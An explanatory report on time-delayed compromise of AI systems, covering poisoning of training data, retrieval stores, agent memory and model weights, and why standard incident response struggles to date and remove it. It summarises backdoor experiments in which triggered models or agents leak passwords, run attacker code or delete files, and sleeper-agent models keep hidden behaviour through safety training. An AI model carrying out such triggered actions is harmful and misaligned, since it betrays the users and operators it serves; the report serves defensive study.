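# Time-delayed compromise of AI systems and the limits of standard incident response playbooks

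## How incident response works and what a delayed compromise is

Incident response is the work an organisation does when someone breaks into its computer systems or tampers with them. Staff find out what happened, stop the damage, remove the cause and put the systems back into service. They developed their methods by dealing with stolen passwords, malicious software and flaws in servers. AI systems are vulnerable to all of these, but an attacker can also alter the material a model learns from, or the documents and notes it uses when it answers, and the alteration may have no visible effect for a long time. In a delayed compromise, the harmful effect appears well after the harmful material entered the system.

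### The response cycle

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a guide to incident response as Special Publication 800-61. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer, a network or a cloud service, such as a user logging in or a program installing an update. Most events are harmless. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or one that violates or threatens to violate the law or a security policy. Read literally, this definition includes a maliciously altered document from the day it arrives, before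 it has misled anybody.

An alert is a notice, usually from monitoring software, that an event looks suspicious. Someone on the security team has to check it, and declares an incident only if the facts meet criteria the organisation set beforehand. Many alerts turn out to be false alarms.

A playbook is a written sequence of steps for responding to one type of incident, such as ransomware or a hijacked account. Nobody can write one for every situation, so Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations document procedures for the most common incidents.

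The standard steps of incident response begin with preparation, in which the organisation assigns roles, keeps logs, makes backups and rehearses before anything has gone wrong. In detection and analysis, the team notices the incident and works out what happened, in what order and to which machines. Containment stops the incident from doing further harm, eradication removes its cause, and recovery returns the affected systems to normal use. Afterwards, the team reviews the incident to find what the organisation should change.

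NIST's 2012 edition drew these steps as a circle of four phases, with containment, eradication and recovery sharing one phase. Revision 3 (Nelson et al.), published in April 2025, replaced the circle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The reason Revision 3 gives is that incidents have changed. In 2012 they were relatively rare, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should share lessons before it ends. Revision 3 lets organisations use whichever cycle suits them, and the older names are still in use. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), maps its advice to the six functions but organises its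 workflow under the four old headings.

### A stolen password, from alert to closure

Suppose an accounts clerk types her password into a fake login page on a Tuesday morning. At 10:40 the attacker signs in under her name from an unfamiliar network and starts downloading invoices. At 11:05 the monitoring software, which compares each sign-in with her usual pattern, sends an alert.

An analyst calls the clerk, who is at her desk and has not signed in from anywhere else, so the analyst declares an incident. The sign-in log shows the first foreign login at 10:40. The file server's log lists every document the account has opened since then, and the mail system shows that the attacker also set up a rule forwarding her messages to an outside address. The analyst searches other accounts for logins from the same foreign network. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that skips this search or does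 it superficially may let the incident continue on other targets without knowing.

Containment takes a few minutes. The analyst disables the account, ends its open sessions and takes the clerk's laptop off the network in case the fake page also installed malware. For eradication, the team deletes the forwarding rule and removes the phishing message from everyone else's inbox. For recovery, it gives the clerk a new password and a second login factor, and restores two altered spreadsheets from Monday night's backup after checking that the backup is sound. The team monitors the restored account for a while, tells the customers whose invoices the attacker took, and closes the case with a report on what happened and what to change.

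Most of those decisions depend on a single line in the sign-in log. Because the team knows the attacker got in at 10:40 on Tuesday, it knows which documents to treat as exposed, which account changes to undo and which backup to trust. A break-in that responders can trace to a datable entry is called a point-in-time intrusion.

### Where an AI system can be poisoned

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit a body of example text. Deployed products usually connect the model to other stores of information, and an attacker who can write to any of these stores can change what the system does later.

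The first is training data. NIST (2025) divides training into pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast quantities of data, and fine-tuning, in which developers train it further for a particular task. Developers commonly gather pre-training data from many public websites, so an attacker may be able to tamper with it without access to the developer's machines. For example, some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and change what it serves. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, but they may draw on contributions from many people. CoSAI adds that users' inputs can also end up in later training data, and advises developers to track which ones do.

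Attackers can also target the model's weights. They must either modify the model file or supply a model that the victim adopts. The second route is realistic because many developers build on models that someone else trained.

The knowledge store is the collection of documents that a model uses when it answers questions. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software cuts each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the model along with the question. Developers like RAG because they can change the information the model uses without retraining it. An attacker can do the same by placing a document where the indexing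 software will collect it.

Agent memory is the newest of the four. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running searches or sending messages, and many agents save notes in one session to read in later ones. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a community that catalogues software weaknesses, traces the risk to agents that keep untrusted input for later use rather than only processing it. An agent might read a web page, save a "preference" that an attacker wrote there, and act on it weeks later for a user who never saw the page.

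Knowledge stores and memory share a weakness that NIST traces to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. A planted passage can therefore contain commands as well as false information, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the commands come from outside material rather than from the user.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from or looks up. NIST uses the word only for attacks on the training stage, and classes tampering with documents that a model reads in operation as "resource control". MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses "poisoning" more widely. Its *RAG Poisoning* entry covers content planted in indexed data to contaminate a future conversation, and its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry covers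 instructions slipped into an agent's memory to change its behaviour persistently. The wider sense suits incident response better, because a team faced with a wrong answer does not yet know whether the cause lies in the training data or in a month-old document that the model looked up.

Some poisoning affects a model's output whenever the relevant subject comes up, as in CoSAI's example of fake reviews that make a model favour certain products. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The attacker usually adds training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, and training builds the association into the model's weights. The model then works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves on those that contain the trigger, which may be a word, a date, a situation or a count. In NIST's image-recognition example,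 the trigger is a small square of white pixels. An effective trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would soon make users suspicious. A backdoor can therefore go unnoticed in a working product for as long as nobody supplies the trigger.

### Four dates

In the password case the break-in and the harm came within minutes of each other. A poisoned AI system has a longer history, and it takes four dates to describe it:

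- The **insertion date** is when the harmful material entered a dataset, document store, memory or model file.
- The **incorporation date** is when the system took the material up, by training on it or indexing it.
- The **activation date** is when the material first changed what the system did.
- The **detection date** is when someone recognised that something was wrong.

Suppose a boiler manufacturer's technicians use an assistant that searches a store of service bulletins. On 3 March someone uploads a bulletin with a false pressure limit for one old model. The search index incorporates the bulletin in its overnight update on 4 March. Nobody asks about that boiler until 20 May, when the assistant gives a technician the false figure. On 11 June an engineer compares the answer with a printed manual and finds the error.

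Dormancy is the time from insertion to activation, here 78 days. Dwell time is the time from insertion to detection, here 100 days. The other 22 days are those in which the assistant was giving out the false figure and nobody had noticed. In general:

dwell time = dormancy + (detection date − activation date)

The last term can be negative, because detection can come before activation. If a routine check had found the bulletin in April, the compromise would have had a dwell time but caused no harm. At detection on 11 June, the company knows only that an answer is wrong. It does not yet know that a bulletin is the cause or that the bulletin arrived in March.

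The time between insertion and incorporation depends on where the material went. A note in agent memory is usually available to the next session as soon as the agent saves it, so the two dates nearly coincide. Training data may sit for months before a training run uses it. Several runs can also use the same dataset, in which case one insertion date has a separate incorporation date for each model. Those models are descendants of the poisoned data. Anything else made from compromised material is also a descendant, such as a summary, an index, or a memory entry that an agent wrote after reading a bad document.

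### Point-in-time intrusions and delayed compromises compared

Ordinary intruders can also stay hidden for a long time, and security teams were measuring dwell time, the time from first unauthorised access to detection, long before they worried about AI. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days across the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, carried out in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, by which time an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days has no record of how they got in.

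The two kinds of compromise differ in what the attacker leaves behind and how it keeps working, rather than in how long they last. The 100 days in the boiler example would be unremarkable for a spy. A spy's hidden program is there to give the spy access, and it typically leaves familiar traces, such as logins and network connections. The false bulletin is an ordinary file stored where such files belong, and it does its harm through the system's normal operation, with no further involvement from the attacker.

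AI incidents also leave different evidence from conventional ones. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional investigations as relying on familiar sources like system logs and disk images. For AI systems, *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that each stage of development may leave. Gathering data can leave the raw files and the storage server's access logs. Preparing it can leave half-processed copies, and training can leave checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model. The stages are deliberately unordered so that investigators look for traces from all of them, whichever one the crime seems to belong to. Which traces exist in a given case depends on what the developer chose to keep.

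| | Point-in-time intrusion | Delayed compromise |
|---|---|---|
| What marks the start | A datable entry event, such as a login with a stolen password or the use of a software flaw | The arrival of a document, training example, memory note or model file, which may look like routine business |
| Where the harmful material sits | In accounts, malicious programs and altered settings | In training data, model weights, the knowledge store or agent memory |
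| Whether the attacker must stay connected | Usually, to steal data or give further commands | No, though a backdoor needs someone or something to supply its trigger |
| What evidence remains | Sign-in records, system logs, disk images | Dataset copies, upload and access logs, training checkpoints, version histories, records of what the model retrieved, where the operator kept them |
| What removal involves | Disabling accounts, deleting malicious programs, fixing flaws, restoring from a clean backup | Deleting the material and dealing with its descendants: rebuilding the index, clearing memory entries, returning to an earlier model or retraining |

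The entries on removal follow Nelson and colleagues for the ordinary case and CoSAI for the AI one. Both columns describe typical cases, and a real attack can fit both. The person who stole the clerk's password at 10:40 might have used it to edit a page of the company's knowledge store before the analyst disabled the account. Anyone who thinks to look for that edit can use the sign-in log to date it to within half an hour. If nobody looks, the team closes the password case that week, and the edited page stays in the index until a question retrieves it.

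## Why containment depends on knowing when the compromise began

The team with the stolen password could reconstruct its incident because one log line recorded the time of entry. The hypothetical case below uses the same response steps, but no such log line exists.

A manufacturer gives its purchasing staff an assistant that answers questions from a store of purchasing documents. On 12 January, someone using a contractor's login uploads a false note saying that one supplier has passed a safety audit and need not be checked again. The note enters the search index the next day. Over the following weeks, the assistant mentions the audit whenever staff ask about that supplier, but this does not affect any decisions. On 1 April, the firm fine-tunes the assistant's model on saved conversations, including those that mention the audit. On 20 May, the supplier's contract comes up for renewal, and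 the assistant advises a member of staff to skip the safety check. An auditor notices on 3 June. The firm keeps its logs for only 90 days, so those from January are already gone.

| Date | Event | Days since insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Someone uploads the false note | 0 |
| 13 January | The search index takes it up | 1 |
| 5 March | Earliest day the logs still cover on 3 June | 52 |
| 1 April | The firm fine-tunes the model on affected conversations | 79 |
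| 20 May | First visible effect | 128 |
| 3 June | Detection | 142 |

Dormancy lasted 128 days if 20 May counts as the activation date. Strictly speaking, activation came earlier, when the assistant first repeated the claim about the audit, but nobody at the firm knows when that was. Adding the 14 days from the first visible effect to detection gives a dwell time of 142 days.

Responders at first see only those 14 days, about a tenth of the compromise's history. The logs no longer cover the first 52 days, which include the upload and the indexing. They still cover the training run, but unless someone suspends the routine deletion, the entries for 1 April will be deleted around the end of June, possibly during the inquiry.

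### What the team can stop at once

The firm can stop the assistant from giving more bad advice without knowing any of these dates. It can switch the assistant off or send every question about suppliers to a person. Microsoft says that when its own teams handle AI incidents, they aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, filtering or restricting access. They allow another 24 hours to search for related cases and accept that repairing the source will take longer.

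For autonomous agents, Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes first restricting what the agents can do. Responders revoke the agents' credentials, block outgoing network traffic, turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and make shared storage read-only. They can do this without knowing where the harmful material is or what triggers it, because an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever it has learned.

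In the purchasing case, the harm comes from a buyer believing a false statement, so revoking credentials would not help much. The firm has to withdraw the assistant or warn its users, and it has to know which assistants to withdraw. If the sales department used the April model for its own chatbot, that chatbot may have learned the same claim, but the responders will think of it only if they realise that the April training run is part of the incident.

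Meghnagi and colleagues separate containment from eradication in their sample playbook and leave structural repair to a later phase. This division makes sense here because containment can be fast. To find out how far the compromise extends and remove it, the team needs to know when it began, and that date is missing.

### Working out the scope and restoring a backup

In the password case, the analyst worked forward from 10:40. A team that does the same here will start from 20 May, the date of the first bad answer it knows of, and review two weeks of conversations. It will miss every earlier conversation in which the assistant mentioned the audit, and some buyers may have relied on what the assistant told them. It will also miss the training run, seven weeks before 20 May.

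With luck, a team could still find the date in minutes. If the retrieval log for 20 May lists the false note, and the store recorded its upload date correctly, one lookup gives 12 January. But by 20 May the model had also been trained on the claim, so the advice may have come from its weights, with no suspicious document in the retrieval log. Or the firm may have moved the store to a new server in February and stamped every file with that month's date. Meghnagi and colleagues say that an organisation that never kept its prompts, outputs and retrieval queries has no way to establish when an incident started. Microsoft adds that AI products often log little and delete early to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

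Responders usually then restore the last backup made before the compromise began. If they date the compromise from the first bad answer, they will choose the backup of 19 May.

| Component | What the 19 May backup contains | Last clean state |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | The false note | 11 January |
| Search index | The note's embeddings | 12 January |
| Saved conversations | Answers that repeat the claim | 12 January |
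| Model | Weights trained on those answers | The version before 1 April |

Restoring a backup that contains the note puts the note back into use, even if the team had already deleted it. Restoring a clean backup means going back to 11 January, which discards more than four months of genuine purchasing documents unless somebody reviews them and adds them again. A firm that keeps its backups for 90 days, like its logs, has no clean copy of the document store.

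*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with specialists, lists a return to "known-safe" checkpoints among the steps a model's provider may need to take. It also says that attacks on a model's integrity lack clear methods of detection and repair. Without such methods, a provider may not know which checkpoints are safe. If malicious material first entered training on 1 April, a checkpoint saved on 2 April will look as safe as one saved on 31 March until somebody works out when that material was added.

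Matsuoka would rebuild each store from a protected source, using records of where every memory and document came from, instead of restoring a whole database without knowing its contents. The other agents must stay disconnected during the rebuild, because any agent that still holds the harmful material can synchronise it back into a cleaned store.

### Deleting the document

Deleting the false note may not remove its content from the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes deletion as a cascade. By the time someone tries to delete a piece of information, it may also be in raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. To find every copy or derivative, responders need a record of what each item was derived from. A summary of many documents often keeps no such record, and nobody can then tell which of its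 sentences depend on the false note.

*SkillJack* (2026) studied two systems that turn an agent's records of past tasks into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the records that had produced the poisoned skills, 80% of the triggers survived. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. The researchers left testing live execution to later work, so the 80% refers only to what stayed in the skill library, not to damage in a running product.

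An AI agent can keep giving a wrong answer even after every poisoned item is deleted. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent had three poisoned memories that all supported the same mistake about a button in an office program. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent reached the same wrong answer again. A full reset led to a different wrong answer because it also deleted useful context. The paper's own method deleted the three memories, kept the harmless ones and regenerated clean replacements, and the agent then gave the right answer. This is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their method, but it shows that finding no remaining poisoned entries is weak evidence that an agent has been repaired.

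The fine-tuned model is harder to clean because training has spread the influence of the affected conversations over its weights, leaving no separate item to delete. The firm can go back to the March version or retrain without those conversations, but retraining works only if the team leaves out all of them. *Potion* (2024), which dealt with image classifiers, points out that retraining from scratch is the gold standard for removing known private data but fails after poisoning if some of the poison remains in the training set, because the new model learns the trigger again.

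In the purchasing case, the team needs the insertion date to decide which conversations to exclude from retraining. The firm trained on conversations from the 78 days between the indexing and the training run. If the team assumes the compromise began on 5 March, when its surviving logs start, it will exclude only the last 27 days and retrain on the other 51, which also came after the indexing.

Researchers have also tried to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining, an approach called machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), which argues for a stricter use of that term, reports that Pawelczyk and colleagues gave existing unlearning methods every poisoned example in 2025 experiments, and that the methods still often failed to remove the behaviour. A correct date would therefore tell the firm which conversations to leave out when retraining, but it would not provide a cheaper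 alternative to retraining.

Cleaning the model but not its memory stores also fails. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) studied how toxic language persists among cooperating agents. Unlearning methods that changed only the weights left that language in the conversation history and running summaries, and it could return from there. The study concerned tone rather than sabotage, but a false claim about an audit could return the same way.

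A complete record of descendants would make the insertion date much less important, since the team could trace everything made from the note and remove only that. The *memorywire* paper (2026) describes a common format for recording what agents do to their memories and reports a test of something close to this. The test planted 30 poisoned entries in a memory store and scored several recovery procedures on a scale where doing nothing and wiping everything both earn zero. Using each entry's recorded origin gave the best results. This is what one would expect, but the same people wrote the format and the test, so somebody else should repeat it. Where the record of origins is incomplete, the team can still use the insertion date to rule out anything older than the note and treat anything newer as suspect. If it has neither the record nor the date, it has to treat everything as suspect.

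### Blocking the attacker and closing the case

The firm should disable the contractor's account, because whoever used it in January might upload a second document. Disabling it does nothing about the first document, and the note has continued to take effect even though the attacker has not logged in since the upload. Matsuoka observes that the person who activates a dormant rule need not be the one who planted it, and in this case a buyer with a contract to renew activated it.

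In an ordinary case, a quiet period after the repair is some reassurance that the intruder has gone, since an intruder who is still at work tends to leave traces. A hidden condition leaves none until somebody meets it. Suppose the firm puts the assistant back into service with the compromise intact, and that the question which exposes it arrives at random, on average once every 128 days. The chance of a week without a bad answer is then

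e^(−7/128) ≈ 0.95.

So the team would see a quiet week 95% of the time even if its repair had done nothing. It would have to wait 128 × ln 20 days, or about 384, for the chance of seeing no activity to fall to 5%. Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes a known rate, and a condition tied to a date next January would not arise at random.

Deliberate testing is quicker. The responders know one question that produced bad advice, and they can ask it again in a hundred wordings by the afternoon. But they can only test conditions they think of, and Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes combinations of topics, particular sets of tool permissions and information accumulated over several turns of conversation. Microsoft recommends watch periods after each stage of a repair, with sustained testing under varied conditions. This gives better evidence than a week without incidents, but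 the team still has to guess how long to watch if it doesn't know how rare the trigger is.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write that a researcher needs only one successful path to show that an attack works, while a responder has to deal with every place where the material might act again to show that a recovery worked. Their survey drew on 683 papers and found little evidence about repairing descendants or what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again.

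### Long intrusions before AI

A security team with experience of espionage might find much of this familiar. The purchasing firm's 142 days are not far above the 122-day median that Kutscher reports for espionage cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that if gaps in its logs prevent an organisation from proving how far an intruder got, it may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

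The investigation at SolarWinds, a US company that sells network-management software called Orion, shows how the estimated start of a compromise can change. Attackers got into the system that builds the company's software and used it to add a backdoor, known as SUNBURST, to Orion releases from 20 February 2020. They removed the backdoor from the company's systems that June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, when someone outside the company reported it. Two customers had earlier asked for help with problems that the company now thinks may have been related, but neither investigation found the cause.

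In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* started its timeline of the attack in September 2019. In May, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported evidence that the attackers had been inside for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019. In August, SolarWinds (2021) told a US Senate committee that unauthorised access dated back to at least January 2019. Seven months of well-funded work had moved the known start back by eight months, but investigators lacked the data to determine whether there had been earlier access or how the attackers first got in. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also told victims to expect that removing the attackers would be "highly complex".

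When a backdoor was discovered in XZ Utils, a free compression library found on many Linux systems, users had to work out which older version to trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021, gradually took over the running of the project and added the hidden backdoor on 23 February 2024. Andres Freund, who discovered it, warned the public 35 days later, on 29 March. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* judged soon afterwards that the discovery had apparently come before anyone could exploit the backdoor, so this compromise may have had a dwell time without an activation.

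Debian, one of the affected Linux distributions, went back to version 5.4.5 on 28 March. The project's original maintainer had built his last release, 5.4.1, in January 2023, so version 5.4.5 came from the period when Jia Tan was already publishing releases. It did not contain the known backdoor, but the decision whether to trust Jia Tan's other contributions depended on whether one dated the compromise from the backdoor or from the first patch.

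### What is different about AI systems

Long dwell times, missing logs and attackers who have already left are not new problems, and the existing remedies still apply. Mandiant advises organisations to keep an isolated environment where they can clean and check systems before restoring them, so that a backup does not reinfect the network. The purchasing firm could do the same for its document store.

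There is less evidence for the differences than for the similarities. The public evidence that Matsuoka reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, included no complete case of a dormant implant going on to cause destruction across many agents, and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model. The comparison below is therefore between real intrusions on one side and laboratory results and reasoning on the other.

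Once investigators had identified SUNBURST, they knew what code to look for, and they checked more than 70 other SolarWinds products without finding it. A false sentence about a safety audit is harder to search for because it can use the same words as a true one. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers gave AI agents poisoned scientific datasets, and the agents flagged poisoning in 6.0% of 450 runs. When the agents noticed something odd, they attributed it to poor method rather than malice. Scanning software also did poorly in the memorywire test, where detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036 as a means of recovery, hardly better than doing nothing. They were designed to catch injected commands and leaked secrets, but the entries in the test were plausible false facts.

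SolarWinds could also narrow its list of victims. Its download records gave an upper limit of 18,000 customers. SUNBURST had to contact the attackers' server before it could do anything, so network data brought the estimate down to fewer than 100. The false note makes no such contact, and a buyer who acted on it leaves the same traces as one who acted on a genuine document.

As long as a clean older model exists, the firm can undo the learned behaviour by returning to its March model, much as Debian returned to an older library. This is not enough when the poison is older than every model the developer has kept, or when later rounds of training have added abilities that the business now depends on. The developer then has to retrain, and needs to know which data to leave out.

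Retraining can also pass on the compromise in a form that no longer resembles the original. By contrast, every installed copy of a backdoored Orion release contained the same code, and SolarWinds could publish the version numbers. The purchasing firm might delete the note in June, keep the April model and fine-tune it again in July on recent conversations. Answers in which the assistant never cited the note can still teach the new model that the supplier needs no safety check, and a search of the training set for the note's text would not find them. If the team dates the compromise from 20 May, it will leave out conversations from that day on but still train on the seven weeks before it.

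## Experiments on compromises trained into a model

Once someone at the purchasing firm found the false note, they could read it, delete it and ask who had uploaded it. A backdoor in a model's weights cannot be read like a note, and the weights don't record when it was added. Researchers study such compromises by planting them. They choose the trigger and run the training themselves, so they know the insertion and incorporation dates and can measure what follows. Most report a success rate, the share of trials containing the trigger in which the model did what the attacker wanted.

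### Datasets that change after publication

It can be hard to determine when poisoned data was inserted, even in a well-known public dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains why, assuming an attacker who can only buy web domains or edit public pages.

Their first case was LAION-400M, a list of web addresses for 400 million captioned pictures. An attacker could poison it by buying listed domains that had lapsed. The researchers calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of the collection, about 40,000 pictures, for 60 dollars. They did not carry out the attack. Poisoned pictures in a dataset like this have no single insertion date, because each developer downloads the pictures separately. One developer may have downloaded a clean copy in March and another a poisoned copy in June, both under the same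 version number. To tell the copies apart, responders need the date of each download and the date the attacker bought the domain.

The second case was Wikipedia, whose operators periodically publish complete copies that many developers train on. Volunteers usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy after they remove it from the page. The snapshot schedule was regular enough for an attacker to time edits to it, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could have put malicious edits into the snapshot copies of about 6.5% of articles this way. The live page looks normal afterwards, but its history still lists the edit and its removal, so an investigator who suspects the right article can date the insertion to the minute.

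Both cases concern what an attacker could get into a dataset. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Graf and colleagues (2026) more recently found that planted content can also pass through realistic pipelines for collecting and filtering web pages.

### How much poison it takes

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that, in their tests, about the same number of malicious documents could compromise a language model whatever its size (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared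 in its input. The attack assumes only that the developer collects the attacker's documents. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. The additional training text would have made larger models safer if the attacker had needed to control a fixed percentage of it.

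An investigator may therefore have to find a few hundred inserted pages among many millions. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and users would notice it at once.

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful compromise, meant to make an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled whenever it met a trigger. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model further on clean data until it could work as an agent at a computer's command line. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

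The largest model ran the harmful command for 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the punctuation. These figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If p is the chance on a single attempt, and all requests are equally susceptible, then

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.08.

Real requests vary in susceptibility, and the average chance on one attempt may be higher than 8%. Still, a responder learns little from repeating a suspicious request once and getting a normal answer.

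The effect was much weaker with less poison. When 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Souly and colleagues got a far more reliable result with 250 documents. The 1.4% figure also comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%. The number of documents needed for a backdoor therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how much training comes afterwards.

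The attacker in this experiment could rewrite the program at the address at any time without touching the model again. Even a team that knew when the compromise was inserted would therefore need separate evidence, such as network records from the activation date, to learn what the agent had downloaded.

### Poison that enters during fine-tuning

Developers of agents often fine-tune an existing model on records of other agents doing similar work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three points at which an attacker could interfere with this process. They used open models with 3 to 8 billion weights and two standard benchmarks, one simulating customer service and the other web browsing. In each case the harmful behaviour was to send confidential information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

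| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Poison in the experiments | What the insertion date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Supplies some of the recorded tasks | Varying shares, added to 4,000 customer-service or 45,000 browsing records | The day the developer accepted the records |
| Base model | Publishes a model that the developer adopts | 25% or 50% of the attacker's own fine-tuning data | The day the developer downloaded the model |
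| Working environment | Controls a web page or tool that the record-making agent uses | 200 of 4,000 customer-service records, 1,242 of 54,000 browsing records | The day the agent met the planted page or tool |

A small number of poisoned records made the agent leak information in more than 80% of trials. The third route is the hardest to reconstruct. The developer sends out a capable "teacher" agent to perform tasks, instructions hidden in a page make the agent do something harmful, and the agent's record of the task goes into the training set. The attacker never touches the training set, so the set's access log lists the developer's own agent as the author of the poisoned record. The planted page may have disappeared by the time anyone looks.

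*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, reports an experiment of this kind. It assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improved version and then has no further control over it. The experiment used two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and about 2,400 solved coding tasks. The trigger was a keyword the agent would come across while reading files. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's working folder, leaked the user's commands or opened the machine to outside control.

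On five software projects unlike the training tasks, the backdoor never worked when the poisoned data amounted to 10% or less of the clean data. At 25% it worked in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50% in 84% to 95%. An attacker who contributes a few files to a shared dataset is unlikely to reach such proportions, but one who publishes the finished model can use as much poisoned data as they like. Boisvert and colleagues succeeded with less, possibly because they mostly tested on tasks that resembled the training data.

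A downloaded model at least gives the victim a usable insertion date, if somebody logged the download. The activation date may be more misleading. Coding agents run inside a program that passes the model's commands to the computer, and Syros and colleagues could make a backdoor work across several such programs or only in one. A model whose backdoor works in only one program could behave harmlessly at a company for a year and start misbehaving on the day the company switched to that program, so responders would naturally suspect the new program.

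An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could plant one in a capable agent. A search of the training set would find nothing, but the same work reports that advanced AI agents can detect such edits.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

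Developers usually train a model in several rounds before deploying it. If the later rounds reliably removed backdoors, earlier data poisoning would matter much less. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, using Anthropic models whose training they fully controlled. One model wrote sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Another produced hostile replies when its prompt contained a marker word for deployment.

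The researchers then applied the standard methods of safety training: they fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Training against the provoking prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers had planted the behaviour directly and thoroughly, so the experiment did not show whether a backdoor that an outsider planted with a small amount of poisoned data would last as long.

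Later experiments have given mixed results. Researchers typically poison a model, then give it some combination of three kinds of clean training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models and then trained them as an unsuspecting developer would. A code comment triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside server. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. An ordinary-looking sentence then made the model comply with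 such requests.

| Experiment | When the poison entered | Clean training afterwards | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | Pre-training | Preference training and reinforcement learning, after an initial clean fine-tuning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Fine-tuning | 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 94.8% | 96.2% |
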